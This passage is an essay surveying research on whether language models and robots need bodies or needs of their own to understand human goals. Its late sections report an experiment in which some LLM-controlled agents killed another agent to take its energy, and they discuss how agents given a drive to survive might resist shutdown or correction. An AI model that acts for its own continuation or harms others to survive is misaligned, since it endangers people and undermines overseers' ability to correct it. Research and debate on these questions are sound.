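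On the sensory features, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.87. Size made a large difference for Llama 3.1. The version with 8 billion parameters scored −0.16, which means it tended slightly to reverse the human order, while the version with 70 billion scored 0.73. Scores for movement were much lower for Gemini 3 Flash (0.19) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.39), and the larger Llama did slightly worse than the smaller one. The motor score rests on a single feature, self-motion, and the words and questions differ from those Xu and colleagues used. Still, the gap between models and humans seems to have narrowed greatly since GPT-3.5 on sensory features but not on motor ones.

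The same 21 models did far worse when nobody told them which features to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Another language model sorted the answers into four kinds: things people sense or do, inner states and emotions, social matters, and associations between words.
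2. For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the answers was of each kind.
3. They checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of a given kind from people also drew many from the model.

| | Free listing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

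No model did better at free listing than Llama 3.1 70B, and larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones. The leading models listed many more word associations than people did and mentioned far fewer inner states. Asked about shame, a person might mention a hot face and wanting to leave the room, while a model might list "guilt" and "disgrace". The models' answers were also much more similar to one another than to people's answers.

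A second experiment used 236 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers. The best model scored 0.36, against about 0.91 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract words, because models did better on concrete ones. But the best score on concrete words was 0.53, still far below the level for people.

The contrast between the two tasks suggests that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't include it in their answers unless prompted. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this inside two small Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into simpler features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. For most of the 14 rated properties, the best-matching feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. When they strengthened a feature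 connected with inner states, the model listed more inner states.

This matters because understanding a goal includes thinking of the right considerations unprompted. An assistant may answer well when asked whether George would mind an open bathroom door, but may never raise the matter while planning his bath.

But listing properties of single nouns is very different from planning a bath, and a description of George might be enough to get a model to account for his feelings. Part of the gap may also come from training, since developers train most of these models as assistants, and an assistant may treat "shame" as a request for a definition. In the first experiment, people answered about German words, while the models got English translations. The human ceiling also compares whole panels of people, whereas ten runs of one model are more like asking the same person ten times, and one person's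 answers would match a panel's less well. None of this readily explains why models from different companies all mention feelings so rarely.

### Drawing out what a model has learned

A hint might help if language models have sensory knowledge but don't use it. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested this on Qwen3, a family of models trained only on text. They gave the model a picture's caption, told it to imagine seeing or hearing the scene, and let it write roughly a hundred words. They used its internal states as it wrote to find which other captions it treated as most similar. They then compared those captions with the pictures that an image-only network treated as most similar to the original picture. If three of the ten nearest neighbours matched, the score was 0.3.

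Telling the model to "see" made it match the image network more closely and a network trained on sounds less closely, while telling it to "hear" had the opposite effects. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish, without the instruction to "see", the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described rice, omelette and shrimp, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

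Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the match, so the effect didn't come simply from using more visual words. Wang and colleagues also asked a model yes-or-no questions about pictures, giving it only their captions, and telling it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. The experiment compared the model's neighbours with those of another network rather than with people's, so it provides evidence about the information a model could use to recognise things, but no direct evidence about goals.

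Training can improve a model's bodily knowledge more than a hint can. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. On words held back for testing, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, raising the correlation to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's ratings of movement, which remained much less human-like.

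Question-and-answer training on sensory facts, by contrast, barely improved most of the ratings. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training matters as well as its content. Another possible reason is that training on the ratings partly taught the model how people use the scale. Before training, its ratings for sight had a slight negative correlation with people's. Even a model with no idea what things look like would be unlikely to produce that result, and this model can describe how things look, so it probably misread the question. The experiment shows that ratings of a couple of thousand words can make a model much better at labelling how people experience things. If the improvement carried over to practical choices, this training could improve a body model with little data, but Wu and colleagues measured only ratings.

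### Can a paper map fan a fire?

Knowing an object's usual purpose doesn't tell you everything a person can do with it. The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the term "affordances" for the actions an object makes possible for a given body. A chair lets an adult sit and a toddler hide underneath.

More than 20 years ago, the psychologist Arthur Glenberg wrote a series of scenarios, which he later revisited with Cameron Jones, to test whether a language program could judge unusual uses of objects. Millhouse and colleagues report that one pair compared "Alice used a map to fan the flames" with "Alice used a rock to fan the flames". People find the first sentence sensible and the second odd. A language model passes if it gives the first a higher probability. Both uses are rare in text, so a model can't pass just by relying on which words often appear together.

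Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can’t Account for Affordances*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to whether an action was possible, and its probabilities accounted for just one third of the effect on people's judgements. Glenberg and Jones describe three of its mistakes in The Conversation: it preferred a stone to a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin to a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun to a sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair.

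Glenberg's explanation is that people simulate the action with their own sensory and motor systems, which a model can't do. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have represented the objects poorly. A system that represented a map as light, broad and stiff enough when folded, and fanning as pushing air, could get the answer without simulating the arm movement.

GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggest that the examples may have been in its training data, or that its size or training on images may have helped. They then found a new question that it got wrong, answering that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. The bulb would hold water if turned over, because its other end is closed, while the cup would be open at both ends.

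Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *CreativityBench* (2026) tested ten of them on problems that require using an object in an unusual way. The models often picked a plausible object but failed to identify which part of it would do the job and why. Gains from increasing model size soon levelled off, and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 such tasks and asked it to list objects, parts and properties first. The lists organised its reasoning but didn't ensure that the chosen part had the properties it needed. For example, a model might suggest turning a screw with a coin without checking that the coin would fit the slot.

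Of all the tests of bodily knowledge, these come closest to testing whether a model understands a goal. If someone wants to get a fire going, the model has to judge whether an unfamiliar object would move enough air. However, the tests cover only the physical side of the goal. A map would fan the fire well, but she would be horrified if it were the one her late father drew on their last holiday together.

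### Fear, desire and a crying baby

Researchers can test a model's understanding of goals directly by giving it a short story and asking what a character wants. Suppose Dan lifts his crying daughter out of her cot, carries her to the kitchen and shuts the door while his wife is asleep in the next room. He probably wants to let his wife sleep. That answer identifies a goal, but the model's training text may have included dozens of stories about tired parents.

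A better test changes only one fact. If Dan's wife is in the kitchen warming a bottle, the same actions suggest that he wants the baby fed. A tester could then add that burnt toast has filled the kitchen with smoke, and ask what Dan would do. In the first story he would look for another room far from the bedroom, but in the second he would need the bottle, not a particular room.

Even a model that passed would have had help from the story's writer, who had already picked out the few facts that matter and put them into words. In a real house, a system would have to notice the sleeping wife among hundreds of other things, and the results on free listing give some reason to doubt that it would always think of her.

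Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, looked for differences that ordinary questions might miss. They recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories in Mandarin, and then of 22 people listening to the recording, using a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten features, including emotion, causality and how social a word is. The researchers used these ratings to predict how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's.

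The models' ratings predicted this about as well as people's did, but the patterns behind the predictions differed. The biggest differences were in emotion, how social a word is, and whether it refers to something living. Larger models came closer to people. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, and the results come from a single speaker, so they may not hold for current models or other storytellers.

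This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that models agreed best with people on features such as pleasantness and excitement. A model can rate "funeral" as unpleasant, as people do, without emotion playing the same part in how it relates "funeral" to other words. The study is relevant to recognising the emotional and social content of words, but it didn't examine what anyone in the stories wanted.

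Singh and Chopra gave models prompts such as "Describe the person who is feeling afraid", and found that the models' internal representations of emotions were arranged roughly as people arrange emotions, by how pleasant and how intense they are. Unlike the ring of colours, this arrangement stayed fairly stable in the later layers. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite work by Nicholas Sofroniew and others at Anthropic that found representations of particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

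Researchers can test whether such a representation affects a model's behaviour by altering it while the model is running, a method called steering. If strengthening the pattern for fear changes what the model writes, the pattern helps cause the model's behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports such changes at every model size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that steering emotions affected reasoning, writing, safety and the behaviour of agents over several steps. Some emotions improved performance, but stronger emotions didn't always have larger effects.

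*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the models have emotions. A representation can affect behaviour without being felt. The emotion it represents may also be a character's, since a model writing a thriller has to represent the heroine's fear to predict what she will do. And if the representation helps predict text, it is no surprise that steering works, because changing the representation will change the text.

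Steering therefore gives good evidence that a model can use the concept of fear, which it needs to recognise that a person is frightened or identify what she is trying to avoid. It doesn't show that the model knows what fear is like or cares whether she is afraid. A case where gentleness makes things worse would be a better test of caring than a gentle reply. For example, a man with chest pains might be terrified of hospitals and hoping to hear that he can stay at home.

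## Does a system need needs of its own to understand ours?

A robot may have excellent cameras and hands but no needs of its own. If someone unplugs the robot that washes George, it loses nothing it needs. George needs food, warmth and sleep, and he will die if he goes without them for long enough. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think this difference matters more than any missing sense. In their view, a system that needs nothing can't properly understand what people need and has no reason to care.

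Having needs of its own might help a system understand people or care about them. Most of the philosophical arguments are about understanding, while most of the experiments are about caring.

### What counts as relevant

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an influential version of the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI programs worked from stored facts and rules. It runs roughly as follows:

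1. Any real situation contains countless facts, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to what a person is doing.
2. A program that follows rules needs a rule for picking out the relevant facts. It then needs another rule for when to apply that one, and so on without end.
3. People avoid this regress because their bodies and needs have already organised the situation for them. A thirsty woman who walks into a kitchen notices the tap without first considering the colour of the tiles.
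4. So a machine without such needs can't tell what is relevant in an open-ended situation.

The regress is a serious problem for programs made of rules, but a system can also learn what is relevant. The game player that learned to watch a blue bar had no rule about bars. It learned that the bar mattered because the game ended when the bar was empty, so reward determined what was relevant, as Dreyfus thought needs do. However, what is relevant to a reward may not be relevant to people, as the vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards showed. Language models learn from text what people find worth mentioning, but unless prompted, they still mention inner states much less often than people do. Dreyfus would have expected this, though the models' training as assistants may also explain it.

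Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that things have meaning only for a being that must keep itself going. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Cannon explains this idea with a living cell. The cell makes its own parts, including its membrane, and those parts keep it alive. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. To survive, the cell has to let in some substances and get rid of others, so sugar can be good or bad for it, while nothing is good or bad for a stone. The philosopher Evan Thompson calls the cell's activity sense-making.

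By this standard, a robot that monitored its own battery wouldn't have needs in the full sense, because engineers make and repair its parts. A bacterium would have such needs, but it understands nothing about people. So even if enactivists are right that only living things have a point of view, having one isn't enough to understand someone else's.

### Cannon's argument about alignment

Cannon uses enactivism to argue about how to give AI systems human values. His two arguments fit together like this:

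1. What has value for a being depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what has value for it depends on what kind of being it is.
4. Beings of similar kinds share values.
5. So if AI systems and people were similar kinds of beings, they would share values.

Cannon concludes that developers should make AI systems as similar to people as possible. He contrasts this with a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. Cannon accepts that such a machine might act cautiously, but says it would not necessarily understand people any better.

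The fourth step is the weakest, and Cannon himself gives a reason to doubt it. People are very similar, yet they have built nuclear weapons to use against each other. Sharing a need can even cause conflict, as when two men lost in a desert both need their only bottle of water.

The argument is also about having human values, but a system could understand those values without having them, as a zoologist understands what a bat wants. Cannon points out that his proposal has a drawback, because a machine that became more like us might lose the advantages of being a machine. For example, a care home might want a robot on the night shift because it doesn't get tired.

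### Giving a language model internal states

Kadambi and colleagues propose that developers add internal embodiment to models that process text and images, without requiring the models to be alive. Such a model would track its own internal states over time and act to keep them stable.

The October 2025 preprint lists energy, thermal stress and arousal as states to track. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, the version published in *Neuron* in 2026 doesn't require copying human biology, and the states could include uncertainty, processing load and confidence.

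These states would change what the model finds rewarding. A model low on energy might gain more from resting than from finishing a task. McNulty reports that a model with a better sense of its own state might put off answering or look for more information instead of guessing. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, told UCLA Health that a system without internal costs has no reason of its own to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation.

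Kadambi and colleagues say plainly that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to these models. Their evidence is indirect:

- **Human biology.** Signals from inside the body affect people's emotions, memory and empathy. This shows how people work, but a machine might get similar abilities another way.
- **Errors in current models.** Newer models recognised the upright human figure made of dots without anyone giving them needs, so the earlier models' failures are weak evidence that needs were what they lacked.
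- **Small networks that predict their own internal representations.** Some of these became more efficient at classifying things. Predicting an internal state is very different from needing to keep it within limits, though.
- **Simulated agents with needs.** In some experiments, agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked.

They also propose tests. In one, a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable while working on a task that conflicts with that goal. In another, several models would share an environment in which one model's internal state affected another's, and researchers would see whether the models helped each other.

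The proposal combines states that would have very different effects. A model that tracked its own uncertainty might ask Ines whether she wanted water or tea instead of guessing, which would help it understand her. But it wouldn't learn anything about thirst from knowing that it was uncertain. Simulated energy is more like hunger, but it is harder to see why it would make a model less overconfident, since hungry and exhausted people often make rash decisions.

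### Reward as getting closer to a set point

Researchers have already built simple agents with something like needs, using a method called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed it as a theory of how animals learn. Each internal variable, such as water or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The agent's drive is its distance from the set point, and an action is rewarding if it reduces that distance. For a single variable, the simplest version is:

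drive = |set point − current level|

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose an agent's set point for water is 50 units and it has 42, so its drive is 8. A drink that adds 5 units takes it to 47 and lowers the drive to 3. The reward is 8 − 3 = 5. If the agent had 49 units, the same drink would take it to 54, raising the drive from 1 to 4 and giving a reward of −3. By contrast, an ordinary agent that earned five points for every drink would never have a reason to stop drinking.

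The full formula covers several needs at once:

drive = (the sum over all needs of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

If n > m > 1, an urgent need counts for more. For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. Five units of water are then worth 8² − 3² = 55 to an agent 8 units short, but 5² − 0² = 25 to one 5 units short.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also best keeps the body near its set points. Without this discounting, the total reward would depend only on the agent's first and last states, so nearly dying of thirst in between would not reduce it.

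The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs they don't have yet. In one experiment, animals received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could choose whether to warm up after the cue, and the agents also learned to do so. This supports part of what Dreyfus believed, because the cue became relevant to the agents only through its connection with a need.

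### Having a need and modelling one

The formula also suggests how a system could understand a need it doesn't have. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain animals' appetite for salt, and the calculation can be done without craving salt. Similarly, a program without needs could estimate from Ines's habits how much water she usually drinks, allow for a hot day and a salty lunch, and predict that she would welcome one glass but refuse a third.

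A robot with needs would have to learn the same facts about Ines. It might learn from its own needs that needs grow, compete with one another and fade once met, which is a good first guess about any creature. But a system without needs could get that guess from a few lines of mathematics or from many novels. The guess can also mislead, as it did the robot that expected a tired man to recover as completely as a battery. Even having the same need as someone else isn't enough to understand it. Sailors with scurvy all needed vitamin C, but none of them could tell from their own symptoms what their shipmates lacked.

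An enactivist could object that a number in a computer isn't a need, because the computer's existence doesn't depend on it. That may be right, but then the successes of simulated agents aren't evidence for enactivism either. If a simulated shortage of water does count as a need, needs are easy to create, and many video game characters already have them.

Having needs would matter more if the system also felt them. A machine that had felt thirst might think of wetting a patient's lips without having read about it. But no experiment with homeostatic agents shows that the agents feel anything.

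### Seeing that someone is hungry

An agent can have needs and know about another agent's needs without helping it. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using simulated agents in a set-up inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

In the simplest version, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent with the food can eat it, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores its partner's. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four designs:

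- The agent's drive depends only on its own energy.
- Its drive is the same, but it can also observe its partner's energy.
- It can't observe its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive is added to its own.
- It can observe its partner's energy, and half of its partner's drive is added to its own.

Agents whose drive covered only their own energy rarely passed the food, and being able to observe their partner made little difference. Agents with the added drive kept themselves and their partner alive. Those that couldn't observe their partner passed food very often, just in case, while those that could were better at passing it when the partner needed it. Like the toddler who brings his mother a toy car, the agents that couldn't observe their partner were motivated to help but didn't know when help was needed. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024)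 also found that observing a partner's need wasn't enough to make agents help.

The added drive changes what the agent gains from each action. In a second version, where the agent has to carry the food along a row of five positions, the drive is the square of the energy shortage. Suppose the agent is short by 0.3, its partner is short by 0.8, and food restores 0.1. Eating lowers the agent's own drive from 0.09 to 0.04, a gain of 0.05. Passing the food lowers its partner's drive from 0.64 to 0.49. Half of that reduction, 0.075, counts as a gain for the agent, so it gains more by passing the food than by eating it. Without the added drive, it would gain nothing by passing. If the designers put a minus sign in front of the added drive, the agent would gain when its partner got hungrier.

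Real creatures can't observe one another's energy directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its expression, then used the same method, called a decoder, to work out its partner's. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the second version.

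| | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner's expression, no added drive | 356 | 368 |
| Added drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes the expression and has the added drive | 2,625 | 1,125 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so agents without the added drive gave almost no help. Among the others, learning to read expressions increased average survival. (It is surprising that they helped at all with an untrained decoder, and Yoshida and Man say that explaining this will take more experiments.)

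This is some evidence that an agent's own needs can help it understand another's. But the method worked because the designers gave both agents the same link between energy and expression. A robot that flashes a red light when its battery is low can't learn from its own light what George's frown means, so it would have to learn that from George or other people.

The experiments don't show that an agent must have needs in order to care, either. The agents helped because the designers gave them a half-share of their partner's drive. The designers could give the same motive to a robot that never needs to eat, and it would have less reason to keep the food for itself.

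### Can mortality lead to care?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that agents could come to care about others without designers adding the motive directly. They take two ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger: that a being is part of the world it acts in, and that it always faces the possibility of death. Their proposal has five steps:

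1. The agent is vulnerable. Events in the world can damage its senses, its limbs and even the process by which it chooses actions.
2. It is mortal. Some states are permanent, and nobody will restart it.
3. To survive for a long time, it has to keep its options open. A measure called empowerment captures how much its actions can influence what happens to it later.
4. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it needs to understand them, and it often does better if they can act freely too.
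5. It comes to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself and protects their options along with its own.

Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite the finding that agents helped only when their drives were linked, but this supports the fifth step only if such links can form without a designer. In the most realistic version of Yoshida and Man's experiment, both agents could move around and fetch food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each stood to gain from a helpful partner, but agents without the added drive still didn't learn to help. A defender of the proposal could reply that these agents were very simple and not really mortal, since a new run began whenever one died.

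They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move about more, though nobody had told it to help. The agent's goal was to keep its future states and actions as varied as possible. The states it considered included the pet's, so giving the pet more freedom served this goal, much as the added drive did in the food experiments.

It is also unclear whom such an agent would care about. The fourth step gives it a reason to look after people who are useful to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the welfare of others might also become part of what the agent values for itself, especially if they are reliable and coordinate well with it. But George can't repair the robot or open doors for it, so by that standard it might not become attached to him.

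### Do shared conditions produce shared morals?

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems with bodies would have values no more varied than people's. He is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Cruz accepts that this is possible in principle, but thinks that life in the physical world would rule out most of these goals in practice. He names three conditions that he thinks gave rise to human morality:

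- **Resources are limited.** If two agents need the same thing, each has to take account of the other.
- **Cooperation pays.** No agent can do as well alone as it can with others.
- **Agents share a culture.** They rely on tools, buildings and knowledge that others have made, and have to learn how to behave among them.

He argues that any truly intelligent system would need a body and would therefore face all three conditions. It would then have to answer moral questions, such as what is fair and how to repay a favour.

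But agents that face the same questions can answer them differently. Cruz himself lists conflict and deception among the ways agents can settle a dispute over resources. A crocodile takes account of an antelope only to catch it, and many animals compete for limited food and water without developing anything like human morality.

Cruz gives dogs as an example of animals that fit well into human society. Dogs respond to people's feelings and look to people for guidance, but he says this is partly the result of intense selective breeding. Wolves have much the same bodies and needs as dogs, but people would not trust a wolf to look after a toddler. The example suggests that people can shape a creature's motives, but not that having a body is enough.

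A machine can do harm without seeming intelligent to us. This is a problem for one answer Cruz could give, which is that a machine with values very different from ours wouldn't seem intelligent, since we expect an intelligent being to make sense in our social world.

People with hostile aims are an even clearer counterexample, because they have human bodies, needs and upbringings. A general who cuts off a town's water expects the town to surrender because he knows what thirst is like. His experience of thirst helps him understand the townspeople and makes him more dangerous to them.

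### Same energy, different behaviour

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested what language models do when an agent they control can run out of energy and die. The prompts described the surroundings and possible actions but included no instruction to survive. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. Moving used 2 units and staying still used 1. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other agent and take its energy.

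In a separate test, an agent received instructions to fetch treasure from across a deadly poison zone. All five models in the table always obeyed when the path was safe.

| | Attacked the other agent | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
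| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

Agents often attacked even though they had information that this would kill the other agent. Before one attack, an agent sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy, but it also usually refused to cross the poison.

All the models had the same energy budget, so the budget alone can't explain why some attacked and others shared. The difference probably came from their training. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell to 16.7%, so its behaviour also depended heavily on how it interpreted the situation. It may have been continuing the kind of story in which starving characters fight. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials per condition. Developers have also released many newer models since then.

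Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models habits that favour survival. The models' energy was a number in the prompt, and they lost nothing when it reached zero, so the experiment doesn't show that they had needs. But it does show that a system can act on a simulated need, and a real robot that did so could hurt someone.

### A machine that wants to stay switched on

A system may resist being switched off even if it has no needs. Cannon quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running until it achieves that goal. A machine that needed to survive would still have a reason to keep running after delivering the coffee. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk on what it takes for a system to care, similarly distinguishes systems that are indifferent to their goals, which are more like tools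 and easier to shut down safely, from systems that really care about their goals and are more likely to fight for them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a drive to survive might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect a mortal agent to avoid drastic, irreversible actions because it has learned how much harm they can do.

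Caution about irreversible actions would be useful in a care robot. But for a mortal robot, permanent shutdown is the most irreversible event, so the same caution would give it a reason to resist being shut down. The hope that it would accept correction depends on it trusting the people who correct it, and a shared fear of death doesn't guarantee that trust. Designers could instead penalise irreversible harm to people directly, without making the robot afraid for itself.

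Giving machines needs may also wrong the machines themselves. *Desire homuncularism* argues that a system that really cares about something plausibly has interests, and so deserves some moral consideration. If its needs came with feelings, it could suffer when they went unmet. Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents to have a form of stress, which would signal that their survival is at risk and they have no immediate way to fix this. If the agents had feelings, this stress might be much like dread.

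Training could multiply the suffering, because agents learn by failing. Yoshida and Man trained their agents for a million steps in the second version of the food experiment. If a partner starved every 350 steps or so, one training run would include nearly 3,000 deaths. Networks that small very probably felt nothing, but a more sophisticated agent trained the same way might suffer.

Designers could reduce this risk by having the machine track only states such as uncertainty and processing load, as the *Neuron* proposal allows. Such a machine would be less likely to suffer, but it would have no experience of hunger or pain to draw on when it looked after George. A machine with needs closer to his might learn more from them, but it would be harder to justify leaving those needs unmet.

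## What kind of body or simulation would help, and how much?

Giving a machine needs like George's might make it dangerous or make it suffer, so designers have reason to ask what they could achieve with less. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most like a human life.

| Option | New evidence about human goals | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video, sound and touch | Habits that people rarely write about | What people felt, and what else they might have done | Many people willing to wear cameras |
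| Robot with a non-human form | How people react to its actions | What human movements feel like | Slow practice, repairs and accidents |
| Humanoid robot | Which human-sized places and tools are awkward | Hunger, soreness and ageing | The same, with more joints to control |
| Virtual humanoid | Effects of bodily limits, such as a weak grip | Any need that nobody built in | Computing power and a realistic world |
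| Childhood-like training | Corrections from people as problems arise | A child's own needs | Years of adults' time |
| Detailed model of a body and brain | Perhaps all of one person's reactions | Perhaps nothing | Unknown, and perhaps someone's suffering |

### Recordings of people at work

Film shows things recipes leave out, such as the hand squeezing the lemon. It might also show that a man always leads with his left leg on the stairs, a habit he may not know he has.

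Robots can learn a good deal from such film. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a robot-control model in three stages:

1. It learned to predict people's wrist and finger movements from 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops.
2. It learned from about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at a table, filmed from matching angles.
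3. It learned each test task from 20 or 100 demonstrations on the robot.

The tasks included rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a pack and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. To measure the effect of the human video, the researchers left out the second stage and varied the amount of video. The average task-completion score rose from 0.30 out of 1 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. Human video also raised the success rate of a different robot, which had three-fingered hands, by over 30 percentage points.

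These tests involved only objects and tasks. The robot learned to fill a syringe, but there was no patient, and nobody tested whether it could tell that someone dreaded the needle.

The recordings also don't capture what the people felt. When the model controls a robot, it receives the positions of the robot's joints. The human videos have no such signal, so Zheng and colleagues put a placeholder where it would go. Microphones could record groans, and gloves with pressure sensors could record how hard a hand was squeezing. But a squeeze most people find comfortable might hurt Ines's arthritic hand, and the pressure reading would be the same.

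Developers are collecting far more film. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model called Dyna-2 that learned from a million hours of it. But more film doesn't always help robots. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a study in which too much human data relative to robot data made performance worse, and *EgoStudy* (2026) notes that differences in how people and robots move can limit what carries over. For learning about goals, a bigger problem is that film shows only what people did. If Ines struggles with a heavy pan, replaying the film won't show whether she would have preferred a lighter pan or some help.

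### Robots with and without a human shape

A robot can see how people react to its own actions, which it can't do by watching film. For example, it can hand Ines a jar with the lid already loosened and see how she responds. A robot on wheels with one gripper can do this as well as a humanoid can.

But robots learn slowly. According to *PhysBrain* (2025), cost and lack of variety make it impractical to collect robot data on a massive scale. *HubEgo-100K* cites a project that equated ten minutes of a person handling objects with about three hours of someone operating a robot by remote control.

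A human-shaped body would give an AI more evidence about what takes people effort. A humanoid robot couldn't reach the top shelf and would struggle to get up from the low sofa. People might also behave differently towards it. George might not mind a hoist in the bathroom, but might mind a robot with a face. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) argues that smooth social interaction depends partly on non-verbal signals and on being predictable to others, and a head and hands would make both easier.

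*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that a body alone is unlikely to replace feelings, because a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity. Worry can disrupt a person's appetite and sleep, but a robot working on a difficult problem charges its battery as usual. Engineers could add sensors for heat and damage, but a high reading wouldn't by itself feel bad.

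*What General Intelligence Requires* also notes that a system that learns language before it controls a body develops in the opposite order from people. It adds that concepts such as harm and assault presuppose someone with a body that can be hurt, moved or held down. In an assault, though, that body is the victim's. A judge can recognise an assault on a person whose body is very unlike her own, and a machine might do so with no body at all.

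Moving an AI from watching film to controlling any kind of robot would probably improve its understanding of human goals more than replacing a wheeled robot with a humanoid, because even a wheeled robot lets it test its guesses about people.

### A body in a video game

A virtual body is cheaper to practise with than a physical one because nothing breaks. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small Gemini model to act in video games. The model gets the same view of the screen as a human player and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning.

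Without this training, the small model succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model at 7.0%. The trained agent did nearly as well as experienced players, and about twice as well as its predecessor. In Minecraft, which it hadn't been trained on, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two.

The SIMA Team also gave the model the same written tests before and after training it in the games. Its scores fell by 8.4% in coding, 15.4% in mathematics and 19.5% in science. The team considers these losses modest, but the results show that a model can lose other abilities while it learns to use a body.

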